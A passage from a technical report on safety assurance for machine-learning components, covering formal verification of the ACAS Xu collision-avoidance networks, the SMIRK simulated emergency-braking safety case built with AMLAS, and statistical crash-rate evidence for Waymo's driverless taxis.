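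Two units have four combinations of cases, but here one split was enough because it also determined the other unit. Ruling out combinations this way is important in larger networks, because 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one.

Reluplex, the verifier built by Katz and colleagues, also postpones splitting by guessing values and repairing them. They illustrate this with the same two-unit network, asking whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at 0 and raises y to 0.5, then raises h₁ and x to 0.5 to match. The sum in the second unit becomes −0.5, so h₂ stays at 0. All the constraints now hold, so Reluplex has shown without splitting that an input of 0.5 works. In the experiments, it split a unit only after five repairs, and splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle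 the rest. Some questions will still take extremely long because the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

### The results of 2017

Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues tested ten properties on the ACAS Xu networks, some on nearly all the networks and others on just one.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
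|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no result for 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 8 |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying the same way: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3 |
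| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No result | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 |
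| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 6 |

The violation of property 8 was a real defect. Reluplex found an input for which the network disagreed with the original table, confirming a discrepancy also seen in simulations. Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it.

Property 2 was false for 35 networks, but the requirement was at fault. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable.

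### Faster tools and larger networks

Verification tools now answer these questions routinely. An annual competition for such tools still uses the ten properties and tests the first four on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 questions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools answered all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found violations in the other 47, most of which probably concern property 2. PyRAT, one of the three, took less than three seconds on many questions, whereas in 2017 Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours for each network on which it proved property 1.

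The competition is also growing, with eleven teams in 2026, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The best tools use graphics processors to calculate bounds for whole layers at once, and split cases only where the bounds are too loose.

The largest network in 2026 was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in each ACAS Xu network. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of VGG-16. It proved only 123 of 200 properties for two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Transformers use functions that do not divide into two linear cases.

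### Rounding errors and false proofs

Many verifiers treat a network as a calculation with exact numbers, but a computer rounds after each step. With the 32-bit numbers used in the ACAS Xu networks, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000. If it subtracts first, the result is 1. Two programs that do these operations in different orders would therefore disagree about whether a ReLU unit with this sum as its input is on. Such extreme numbers are unusual in a real network, but much smaller rounding differences can decide which of two nearly equal scores is lower. A proof about exact numbers could then be correct even though the drone's computer gives the advisory that the proof rules out.

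The verifier's own calculations have the same weakness. Reluplex used rounded numbers because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these measures increase confidence in the result but do not guarantee that it is correct.

Rounding has also complicated the competition. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples with inputs slightly outside the stated limits, which meant that two tools could be answering different questions. If the limit on an input is 1, one tool might prove that there is no violation up to 1 while another finds a violation at 1.00001, and both would count as correct. Since 2026, the inputs of a counterexample have had to respect the limits exactly. The organisers run the network on those inputs with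 one fixed version of the software and tolerate an error of 0.0001 in the output. They do not penalise tools that claimed a proof in these borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a different computer could still produce a different result.

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to provide a valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished tool, made 955 such errors, partly because of a last-minute bug, and α,β-CROWN made one. Vibecheck, which came second, made none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

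The scoring can miss false proofs. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer properties, 77 more than the overall winner, and received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. The lack of a counterexample is weak evidence that all 200 proofs are right, since ACT gave ten wrong answers on other networks and the test set excludes most cases where a counterexample is easy to find.

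A better safeguard would be for each verifier to write out its proof so that a simpler, independent program can check it. The organisers want to require this eventually. Engineers can also require a margin, such as a score for "clear of conflict" at least 0.01 above the lowest score, provided they can show that rounding never shifts the scores by that much.

### Proofs about the whole flight

Even a flawless proof of property 3 would not show that the drone avoids a collision. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second apart when the property applies. In that time, a strong turn moves the drone sideways by only about 20 feet. A safety guarantee has to account for how the aircraft move over time, as *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) points out.

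Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a proof for the whole control loop, in which the networks give a new advisory every second and the drone responds. They defined a collision as the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that obeys immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system.

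The researchers worked backwards from collisions. They divided all possible collisions into about 1.27 million small groups by position, speed, heading and advisory. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They then rounded those positions to a grid and ran the networks to see which positions would have produced the required advisory. They repeated this second by second. If no earlier positions remained, that group of collisions was impossible. If the earlier positions reached a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, the networks had allowed a collision from the start of an encounter.

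The search found collisions within a minute, and they also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed them with the original networks, without rounding. Many involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, and in some of these the system may have started turning the drone too late. In a more worrying case, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

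Simulations could easily have missed some of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters and found an average of 17 collisions per batch for aircraft at the same altitude. For aircraft whose vertical separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none.

Bak and Tran obtained a proof for a drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. The proof applies only to a version of the system that rounds its inputs to the grid, but designers could build that rounding step into the drone. It also rules out collisions only at one-second intervals, although two aircraft meeting head-on can cross the whole danger zone in half a second. Bak and Tran say a more conservative calculation could cover the moments in between.

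By 2026, the competition included proofs that combine a controller with a model of the machine it controls. In one set, the best tools settled all 80 questions about the stability of a simulated quadrotor drone, proving 68 and refuting 12. Another set covers whether a learned safety certificate, similar in purpose to a control barrier function, holds in every state of a simple control task. Three tools settled all 12 questions in that set, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. The networks in these two sets have between 275 and about 4,000 parameters, so proofs about a whole control loop are still limited to much smaller networks than proofs about a single output.

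### The case for class I

Among learned components, the ACAS Xu networks are the clearest candidate for technology class I, which covers AI that existing safety standards can handle. Unlike most such components, they have a specification, the original table. Their five inputs are physical quantities with known limits. The networks do not change in flight and are small enough for a verifier to cover every input in a range. Engineers can therefore treat them much like ordinary software, by writing requirements and proving that the networks meet them.

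The classification is still debatable. A verifier for neural networks is arguably the kind of additional method that would put the component in class II. The ten properties also cover only a small part of what the table specifies. Property 5, for example, applies only to one network and to distances between 250 and 400 feet. Even a class I component can fail its assessment, and the early networks should have failed theirs, given the collisions that Bak and Tran found.

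A network of this kind might become the nearly perfect checker that Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel argument requires. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) doubt that any machine learning model for a real application could be perfect, because failures are easy to find. That may be too pessimistic for a small network with five inputs and a proof of the whole control loop. But the proof would need realistic assumptions about sensors and intruder aircraft, and nobody has yet produced such a proof for the full system.

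### Why the method does not carry over to cameras

The requirement for an approaching intruder was easy to express because distance, heading and speed are inputs to the network. A camera image consists of thousands or millions of brightness values, and no known formula defines "contains a pedestrian" in terms of those values. If engineers had such a formula, they could program it directly instead of training a network.

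In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) describe a requirement for emergency braking that resembles one for ACAS Xu. Braking from any state in a set of safe states must lead to another state in that set. These states consist of the positions and movements of road users, so the requirement assumes that perception has already detected them. It can support a proof about the decision to brake, but not about the network that recognises pedestrians. Rueß and Burton use "semantic gap" for the difference between a system's intended behaviour and its specified behaviour, which they attribute partly to open environments that nobody can describe completely.

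Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. A network is locally robust at an input if its answer stays the same whenever each input value changes by no more than a small amount δ. Katz and colleagues tested this at five inputs to an ACAS Xu network. At one of them, the advisory could change with δ = 0.05, but they proved that it could not change with δ = 0.025.

For images, the starting point is a known picture, and most of the competition's image properties are of this kind.

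| Image task | Change covered | Best result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 classifier | Small changes to between one pixel and the whole image | 18 of 18 proved |
| Simplified object detector, images of 52 by 52 pixels | Small changes to the pixels | 66 of 72 proved |
| Recognising indoor objects | Tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees | 93 of 100 proved, 6 refuted |
| Recognising traffic signs | Changes of 1 to 15 in each pixel value | None of 45 proved, 36 refuted |

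These proofs cover far more images than anyone could test, but they only allow changes to the images that are much smaller than those on a real road. If a pedestrian in a dark coat moves sideways by one pixel in front of a white wall, some pixel values along the edge of her coat change from nearly 0 to nearly 255. A proof that allows changes of up to 15 does not cover even this movement, let alone another person, a different posture or rain.

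Local robustness also does not guarantee that the original answer is correct. If the network misses the pedestrian in the known picture, a proof may show only that it misses her in all the similar pictures too.

Training a network to be provably robust can help, but the results fall far short of what a safety function needs. The competition included a network trained to tolerate changes of up to 8 out of 255 in the pixel values of small photographs of ten kinds of object. It classified 57% of the test images correctly, and a verifier could prove it both correct and robust for only 35%.

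One set of competition questions works around the missing formula by applying the generative models from the taxiing research to cars. A generator produces a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance, another network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks whether the two distances agree. The best tools proved that they agree in 8 of 21 cases and disproved it in 12. This property does concern something that matters on the road, but, as in the taxiing research, the proofs cover only generated pictures.

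Bensalem and colleagues note that object detection is usually specified by a limit on the error rate. A verifier that searches for a single counterexample cannot establish such a limit, because the error rate also depends on how often each kind of scene occurs. Developers therefore have to estimate the rate from tests and argue that their test images represent the conditions in which the detector will work.

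## Arguing that a learned pedestrian detector is safe: the SMIRK braking system

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues from a group of Swedish research institutes and engineering companies present a complete safety case for the learned pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. The code, images and test records are public, so outsiders can check the argument against the test results.

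### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK uses a radar and one forward-facing camera, and brakes only if an object passes every step of this sequence:

1. The radar detects an object, and ordinary code calculates how soon the car will hit it if both keep their speed and direction.
2. If that time is under four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If the network finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. This is the out-of-distribution check.
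4. A few written rules reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. SMIRK brakes at full power.

The pedestrian detector is YOLOv5s, an open-source network with about 7.5 million parameters that draws a box around each person it detects. The second network, an autoencoder, compresses the picture inside the box to 1,024 numbers and then rebuilds the picture from them. It should rebuild a picture accurately only if the picture resembles those it was trained on. If the average squared error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake for it.

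The developers deliberately kept the operational design domain small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear weather, with the sun overhead and no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

### Two hazards and the safeguards against them

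The project's hazard analysis found that SMIRK might miss a pedestrian or might brake for something else, which the developers call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard but the more controllable one, because the driver can still brake for a pedestrian but has almost no chance to counteract sudden full braking.

None of SMIRK's conventional parts can start braking unless the detector recognizes a pedestrian, so the driver is the safeguard when it misses one. Because SMIRK only assists the driver, a miss leaves them no worse off than in a car without SMIRK, unless they have come to rely on it.

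Ghost braking is harder to prevent without relying on the two networks. The radar ensures that there is a real object in the car's path, and the written rules remove absurd cases, but only the networks can distinguish a person from another object.

### From hazards to requirements and data

SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine learning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has an argument template that developers complete with their own claims and evidence. The process uses 34 documents and other items, including the data sets and the trained network.

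In the first stage, developers decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet. SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, so it must avoid both missed pedestrians and ghost braking. Its developers assigned both requirements to the pedestrian recognition component, which includes the two networks and the written rules. According to Hawkins and colleagues, developers making this decision should consider any conventional backup and human oversight, including people's tendency to trust automation too much.

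The second stage turns these duties into measurable requirements, such as finding 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres. SMIRK must also recognise upright people whatever their posture, size or appearance. Engineers from the partner organisations added the requirements on size and appearance during a formal inspection of the specification.

In the third stage, developers specify what data they need to train and test the network. AMLAS calls for data that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For SMIRK, this included covering every distance from 10 to 100 metres and drawing boxes around pedestrians no more than 10% larger than necessary. The developers ran each of the simulator's eight human figures through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and starting points, and added 100 scenarios in which a simple shape crosses the road. They divided the figures and shapes among three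 data sets.

| Data set | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Developers' own tests | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Independent verification | Woman in business clothes, boy, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

This strict separation means that both sets of test images show only people who do not appear in the training data. It also unbalances the training data, which contains no children even though they make up 12.5% of the whole collection, close to their share of pedestrian deaths in Sweden.

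### Training and independent verification

The fourth stage covers training. The developers set the detector's confidence threshold to keep false detections within the limit of 0.1 per 100 images on development data held out from training. But on their own test images, the detector made 0.42 false detections per 100 images within 80 metres, mostly by mistaking cones and spheres for people. The out-of-distribution check rejected all the shapes and reduced the rate to 0.012, while the number of images with a missed pedestrian rose only from 173 to 193.

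In the fifth stage, verification, engineers from another company who had not worked on the network tested it on 208,884 new images. AMLAS allows tests, formal proofs or both, but Borg and colleagues used only tests because they considered formal methods less mature for a network this complex.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with out-of-distribution check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
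| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row understates the detector's performance because the calculation also counts images that contain no pedestrian. In images with a pedestrian, the detector found 99.9% of pedestrians within 80 metres on its own and 98% with the check. The false detections also include real people, mainly distant children, whose boxes were badly drawn, and braking for them would have been correct.

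The verification team concluded that SMIRK met every requirement when it used the check.

### One requirement from hazard to test result

The requirement in the table's last row comes from the hazard of missing a pedestrian. The camera takes ten images a second, so one miss matters little, but several close together can delay braking. The developers therefore required that the component miss a pedestrian within 80 metres more than once in at most 1% of five-image sequences.

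The limit had become 3% by the time of the tests, and Borg and colleagues do not explain the change. With the check, 2.3% of the sequences failed, which is within the 3% limit but above the original one. The detector alone would have easily met either limit, but it made twice as many false detections as allowed. Neither version met all the original requirements on the verification images.

### What the out-of-distribution check rejected

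The check again rejected every simple shape, but it also rejected many people. It raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian by 2,762, and all the additional misses were within 50 metres, where the car has the least room to stop. The construction worker accounted for 2,546 of them, the boy for 203 and the woman for 13.

Each of the three people appears in about a third of the images. SMIRK with the check therefore missed the worker in more than 8% of the worker's images within 50 metres, which is above the 7% limit, even though the overall rate was 3.2%. Borg and colleagues considered children the most difficult group and tested separately whether the results for them met the limits, but they did not test the worker's results separately.

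Without the check, the detector missed the worker in only 54 images, compared with 74 for the woman and 4,126 for the boy, who was mostly too far away. The check then overruled many correct detections of the worker, probably because his clothes looked unlike anything in the training data.

An autoencoder measures how unfamiliar a picture is, and an unfamiliar object can be either a pyramid or a person. In both cases SMIRK leaves the driver in control, which is reasonable for a pyramid but dangerous for a person the driver has not seen. Once the check has rejected an object, SMIRK will not brake for it, even if all later images look familiar. If the check rejects a person in the first image after the radar's warning, SMIRK gives that person no protection. Hawkins and colleagues give an example of the opposite approach, in which a system ignores brief gaps in detecting a pedestrian because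 people do not suddenly disappear.

The check also cannot catch a pedestrian the detector misses, because it runs only after a detection. An early version applied the autoencoder to the whole image. This showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but it failed to reject simple shapes because the background dominated the result. The developers then restricted the autoencoder to the area around the detected object, which probably removed much of its ability to detect that the car had left its operational design domain. This version still could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, so the developers turned it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

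Detection was also weak at the edge of the image. The detector alone missed 16% of people who were partly outside the picture, and the check increased this to 22%. A pedestrian who steps into the road from the side may first appear this way.

### Braking tests in the simulator

In the sixth stage, the developers tested the component in the complete simulated car. They had identified 2,430 combinations of person, speed, distance, starting side and direction, and selected 25 that together include every pair of values, such as a child and a fast car, at least once. They also selected 13 scenarios with simple shapes, and later repeated the tests with random changes of up to 10%.

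SMIRK never braked for a shape. In all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, including four with the construction worker, it started braking as soon as the radar gave a warning. It avoided a collision in 23 of them. In one of the other two, the pedestrian was only 15 metres away when the scenario began, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before the impact.

The other collision is harder to explain. A woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away while the car approached at 16 m/s, and the car hit her at 15.99 m/s. Borg and colleagues say that SMIRK braked but barely reduced the speed. If the car had started to slow by 6 m/s every second after a delay of 0.1 seconds, it would have hit her at about 9 m/s. The brakes may have taken effect late, or the recorded figures may be wrong. SMIRK still met the test's criterion, which was only that it start to brake.

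These tests also provide little evidence of how the radar would perform on a real road, because the simulator gave every person the same radar signature and every shape the same simple spherical signature.

### From test results to a claim of safety

AMLAS connects all this evidence through a hierarchy of claims. The top claim is that the recognition component meets its safety requirements within the operational design domain. One branch covers development and contains the claims that the requirements are valid, the data and training method are suitable, and the independent tests show that the network meets the requirements. The other covers deployment and includes the braking tests and a claim that the rest of the system can tolerate the network's predictable errors.

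SMIRK's main evidence for that last claim is the out-of-distribution check. But the check cannot correct the detector's misses, and it caused most of the misses within 50 metres in the verification data. The claim is therefore sound for ghost braking, but weak for missed pedestrians unless the driver is paying attention.

More generally, the safety case does not connect the requirements to the risk to people. Borg and colleagues took the 93% target from the AMLAS guidance, which gives it only as an example of such a requirement. They report that they confirmed the figure in a feasibility study and in system tests. This shows that SMIRK can reach 93%, but not that 93% is safe enough. To show that, they would need a tolerable accident rate, an estimate of how often drivers fail to brake by themselves, and evidence on how often SMIRK fails in those situations. Under AMLAS, the acceptable level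 of risk should come from the safety analysis of the whole system, but SMIRK's top-level requirement does not state an acceptable level.

Other systems have gaps of this kind too. Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) warn in their survey, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, that traditional ways of setting safety requirements may not apply well to machine learning.

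### Simulated people on an empty road

The verification data contain more than 200,000 images of pedestrians, but these show only three people. The images are therefore very weak evidence about how the detector handles different people, although they are strong evidence about how it handles different distances and walking directions. The car stood still while the developers collected the images, and the scenery hardly changed apart from the clouds. There were no animals, bushes or road signs that the detector might have mistaken for a person. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their examples of things that are not pedestrians were especially limited.

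Hawkins and colleagues want verification data that test a model "to breaking point" with difficult but realistic cases, but SMIRK's verification images mostly repeat the training scenarios with new figures. Developers who use a simulator must also show that it represents the environment in which the system will operate. SMIRK's developers can easily show this because the system operates only in the simulator, but doing so provides no evidence about how it would perform on a real road.

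The developers could add the construction worker to the training data, which would probably stop the check from rejecting him. They would then need new pedestrian figures for an independent test, but they had already used all eight.

The narrow domain also makes ghost braking less serious relative to missing a pedestrian, because ghost braking is dangerous mainly when another vehicle is close behind, and SMIRK's domain has no other traffic. Within that domain, the check prevents a fairly harmless error but makes SMIRK miss more pedestrians. That might be worthwhile on a busy road, but SMIRK's safety case does not cover busy roads.

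Borg and colleagues never intended SMIRK for a real car. They chose a minimal domain so that they could complete every stage, and found that even this domain required a large safety case. They expect the requirements to carry over to real vehicles, and the work on data and deployment to change most. Their industrial partners, who provided half the project's funding, considered the work relevant to their own products but were reluctant to attach their names to anything that might imply liability.

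The best defence of the SMIRK paper is that it gives enough detail for others to find the problems. A reader can find the changed limit and the rejected construction worker in the tables alone. A regulator who received only the overall results would have seen a system that met every requirement. SMIRK therefore makes a better case for using AMLAS to organise and expose evidence than for the safety of its own detector.

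### Work since 2025

Other researchers have begun to widen SMIRK's domain. *PCICF* (2025) presents MoreSMIRK, a larger set of simulated scenes in which groups of pedestrians cross the road, because the original data, which show a single pedestrian, do not represent inner-city junctions. The new scenes widen the domain, but they are still simulated, so they do not address the difference between simulated and real images.

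*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the York method, AMLAS, to systems that learn by trial and reward. Its example is a vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle and spend as little time as possible in unsafe zones. In March 2025, the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy published a broader approach to safety cases for AI and autonomous systems. The broader approach matters for a system like SMIRK because AMLAS covers only the learned component and takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given.

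The shield that researchers tested on the taxiing network in 2025 suggests a different response to uncertain perception. It allows only actions that are safe for every plausible position. SMIRK might similarly slow the car gently when the detector reports a person and the autoencoder disagrees. This would protect the construction worker better than doing nothing, and it would be less dangerous than full braking if the object turned out to be a pyramid. However, this approach would rely on error estimates, as the shield does, and those estimates could fail on people unlike the ones in the test data.

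A safety case must also remain valid when the system changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases depend on stable designs and known failure modes. They propose reusable templates that developers can update as a model changes. They focus mainly on generative AI, whose developers often discover its abilities only after training. SMIRK's network is much simpler and does not change in use, but retraining it to recognise construction workers would make the old test results out of date.

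None of this yet brings learned components up to the standard of conventional ones. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) still see gaps before autonomous AI-based systems can achieve a comparable level of integrity. They expect that combining extensions to existing safety methods may partly reduce these gaps.

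## Driverless taxis and safety evidence from miles driven

SMIRK ran only in a simulator, and its safety case assumed a human driver. Waymo's taxis have carried the public in Phoenix without a driver since 2020. The company began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs the largest service in which learned software drives alone. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. If service experience can show that a learned component is safe, Waymo's record should be able to show it.

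### How Waymo manages safety without a driver

Waymo's main argument is a safety case. Before each release, the company tests the new software or hardware against acceptance criteria for the vehicle's architecture, its driving and how the company operates it. In the safety case, Waymo explains why the criteria and results are enough to show an absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo has published this approach, but apparently not the complete safety case with its evidence, so outsiders cannot check it as they can check SMIRK's.

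A driverless taxi has to be able to stop safely by itself. In earlier safety reports, Waymo described a second onboard computer that can stop the car if the main one fails. This protects well against random hardware failures, but it does not help when the main computer works normally and its software misjudges the scene. Waymo has also described a backup collision-avoidance system, but that system also has to recognise road users, and it is unclear how far it can do so without learned perception.

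Remote staff can give the software extra information when it requests help with an unusual situation, such as a blocked road. Waymo says an independent audit found this remote assistance in line with industry best practice. But the staff do not watch every car continuously, so they cannot help with a pedestrian the software has failed to detect.

Waymo also introduces its service in stages. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes trials on closed courses followed by phased testing on public roads. By November 2026, Waymo had introduced freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

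| Measure | Is it offloading? |
|---|---|
| Safety case | No. It is an argument about the AI and the system around it |
| Safe stop after a computer failure | Only for hardware failures, not for mistakes in perception or judgement |
| Remote assistance | Only when the software contacts a person in time |
| Staged release | No. It limits how many people an unknown fault can endanger |
| Restrictions on where and when the cars drive | Yes, for hazards that people or conventional systems can predict |

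In ordinary traffic, the learned software itself therefore has to provide most of the safety management. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues found no generic methods for a situation close to Waymo's.

### How many miles without a failure are enough

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate *r* per mile, and failures are independent of one another. The probability of driving *T* miles without a failure is then

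P(no failures) = e^(−*rT*)

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, assessors need an event-free record long enough that a system with rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of producing it. The chance of no events over exposure *T* is e^(−*rT*), and setting this to 0.05 gives *rT* = ln 20 ≈ 3. The required exposure is therefore about 3/*r*.

In the United States, about 1.2 people die on the roads for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, the formula gives 250 million miles without a death.

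| Claim at 95% confidence | Rate to beat | Exposure with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer serious-injury crashes than Waymo's human benchmark | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million miles |
| Fewer deaths than the US average | 1.2 per 100 million miles | 250 million miles |
| Deaths at least 80% below the US average | 0.24 per 100 million miles | 1.25 billion miles |
| Less than one failure in 10⁹ hours | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours |

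A fleet of 4,488 cars, the size of Waymo's in November 2026, would have to drive day and night for 76 years to accumulate three billion hours (about 342,000 years) of driving. At an average of 30 mph, the US death rate for human drivers works out to about 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 360 times the limit. A taxi company can therefore hope to show from its mileage that its cars are safer than human drivers, but not that they meet the strictest targets for safety systems.

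If one death occurs during the test, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, so the same claim about the US average requires about 395 million miles of driving.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no practical amount of testing can establish such low failure rates. Combining several versions of a program does not solve the problem, because testing whether the versions fail independently is just as hard.

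In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by a different method. If assessors start with no opinion about the failure rate, and a system then runs for *T* hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without one is *T*/(*T* + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of 1,000 more is only 50%. To claim much more than this, assessors must already have strong reasons, from something other than the test, to trust the system.

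Some safety engineers distrust the method altogether. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls statistical techniques for evaluating safety-related software "controversial". He also points out that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle software whose inner workings nobody can analyse. Developers of large driving networks therefore have few alternatives to statistics.

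### Crash rates up to June 2026

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its figures come from the crash reports that NHTSA requires from operators of automated vehicles. The figures for human drivers come from police records and estimates of miles driven. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves out freeways.

The comparison counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A driverless car that crashes once in 100 miles has the same record as each of them, but would look twice as bad if the humans' one crash were divided by their combined 200 miles.

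The table gives the results for 271.3 million miles. The 95% intervals are exact Poisson intervals calculated from the rounded counts. They leave out uncertainty in the human benchmark, so the real uncertainty is larger.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
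| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |

These counts include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault. Rear-end crashes account for 88 of the 183 injury crashes, and the reduction for these was only 48%, compared with 96% for crashes at junctions.

Waymo produces these figures itself, although its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined Waymo's driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024. They read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, because operators must report scrapes that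 most drivers would ignore.

Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. If the human rate is again treated as certain, the interval around the 68% reduction runs from about 60% to 76%. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

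IIHS has some ties to Waymo. It had to use Waymo's mileage figures, and Waymo's website quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". But the researchers chose their own criteria and published less flattering results. Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. Collision Repair Mag reports that the Austin figure comes from only about 555,000 miles. At the average human rate, a driver would have about two crashes over that distance, so the Austin result is very weak evidence.

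Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two figures cover different periods and types of crash. Part of the gap may also come from Waymo's adjustment for location, which raises the human benchmark if its cars drive mostly in the more dangerous parts of the city.

### How fair the comparison is

Many drivers don't report crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human benchmark to match. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 696 injury crashes over the same distance instead of 1,024, and Waymo would still show a 74% reduction, down from 82%.

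The cars often drive without passengers, so there are fewer people on board to injure. 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the IIHS study, says the cars were empty for nearly half of their miles. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not the seats are occupied. The airbag figures show a similar reduction, which suggests that empty seats explain only a small part of the difference.

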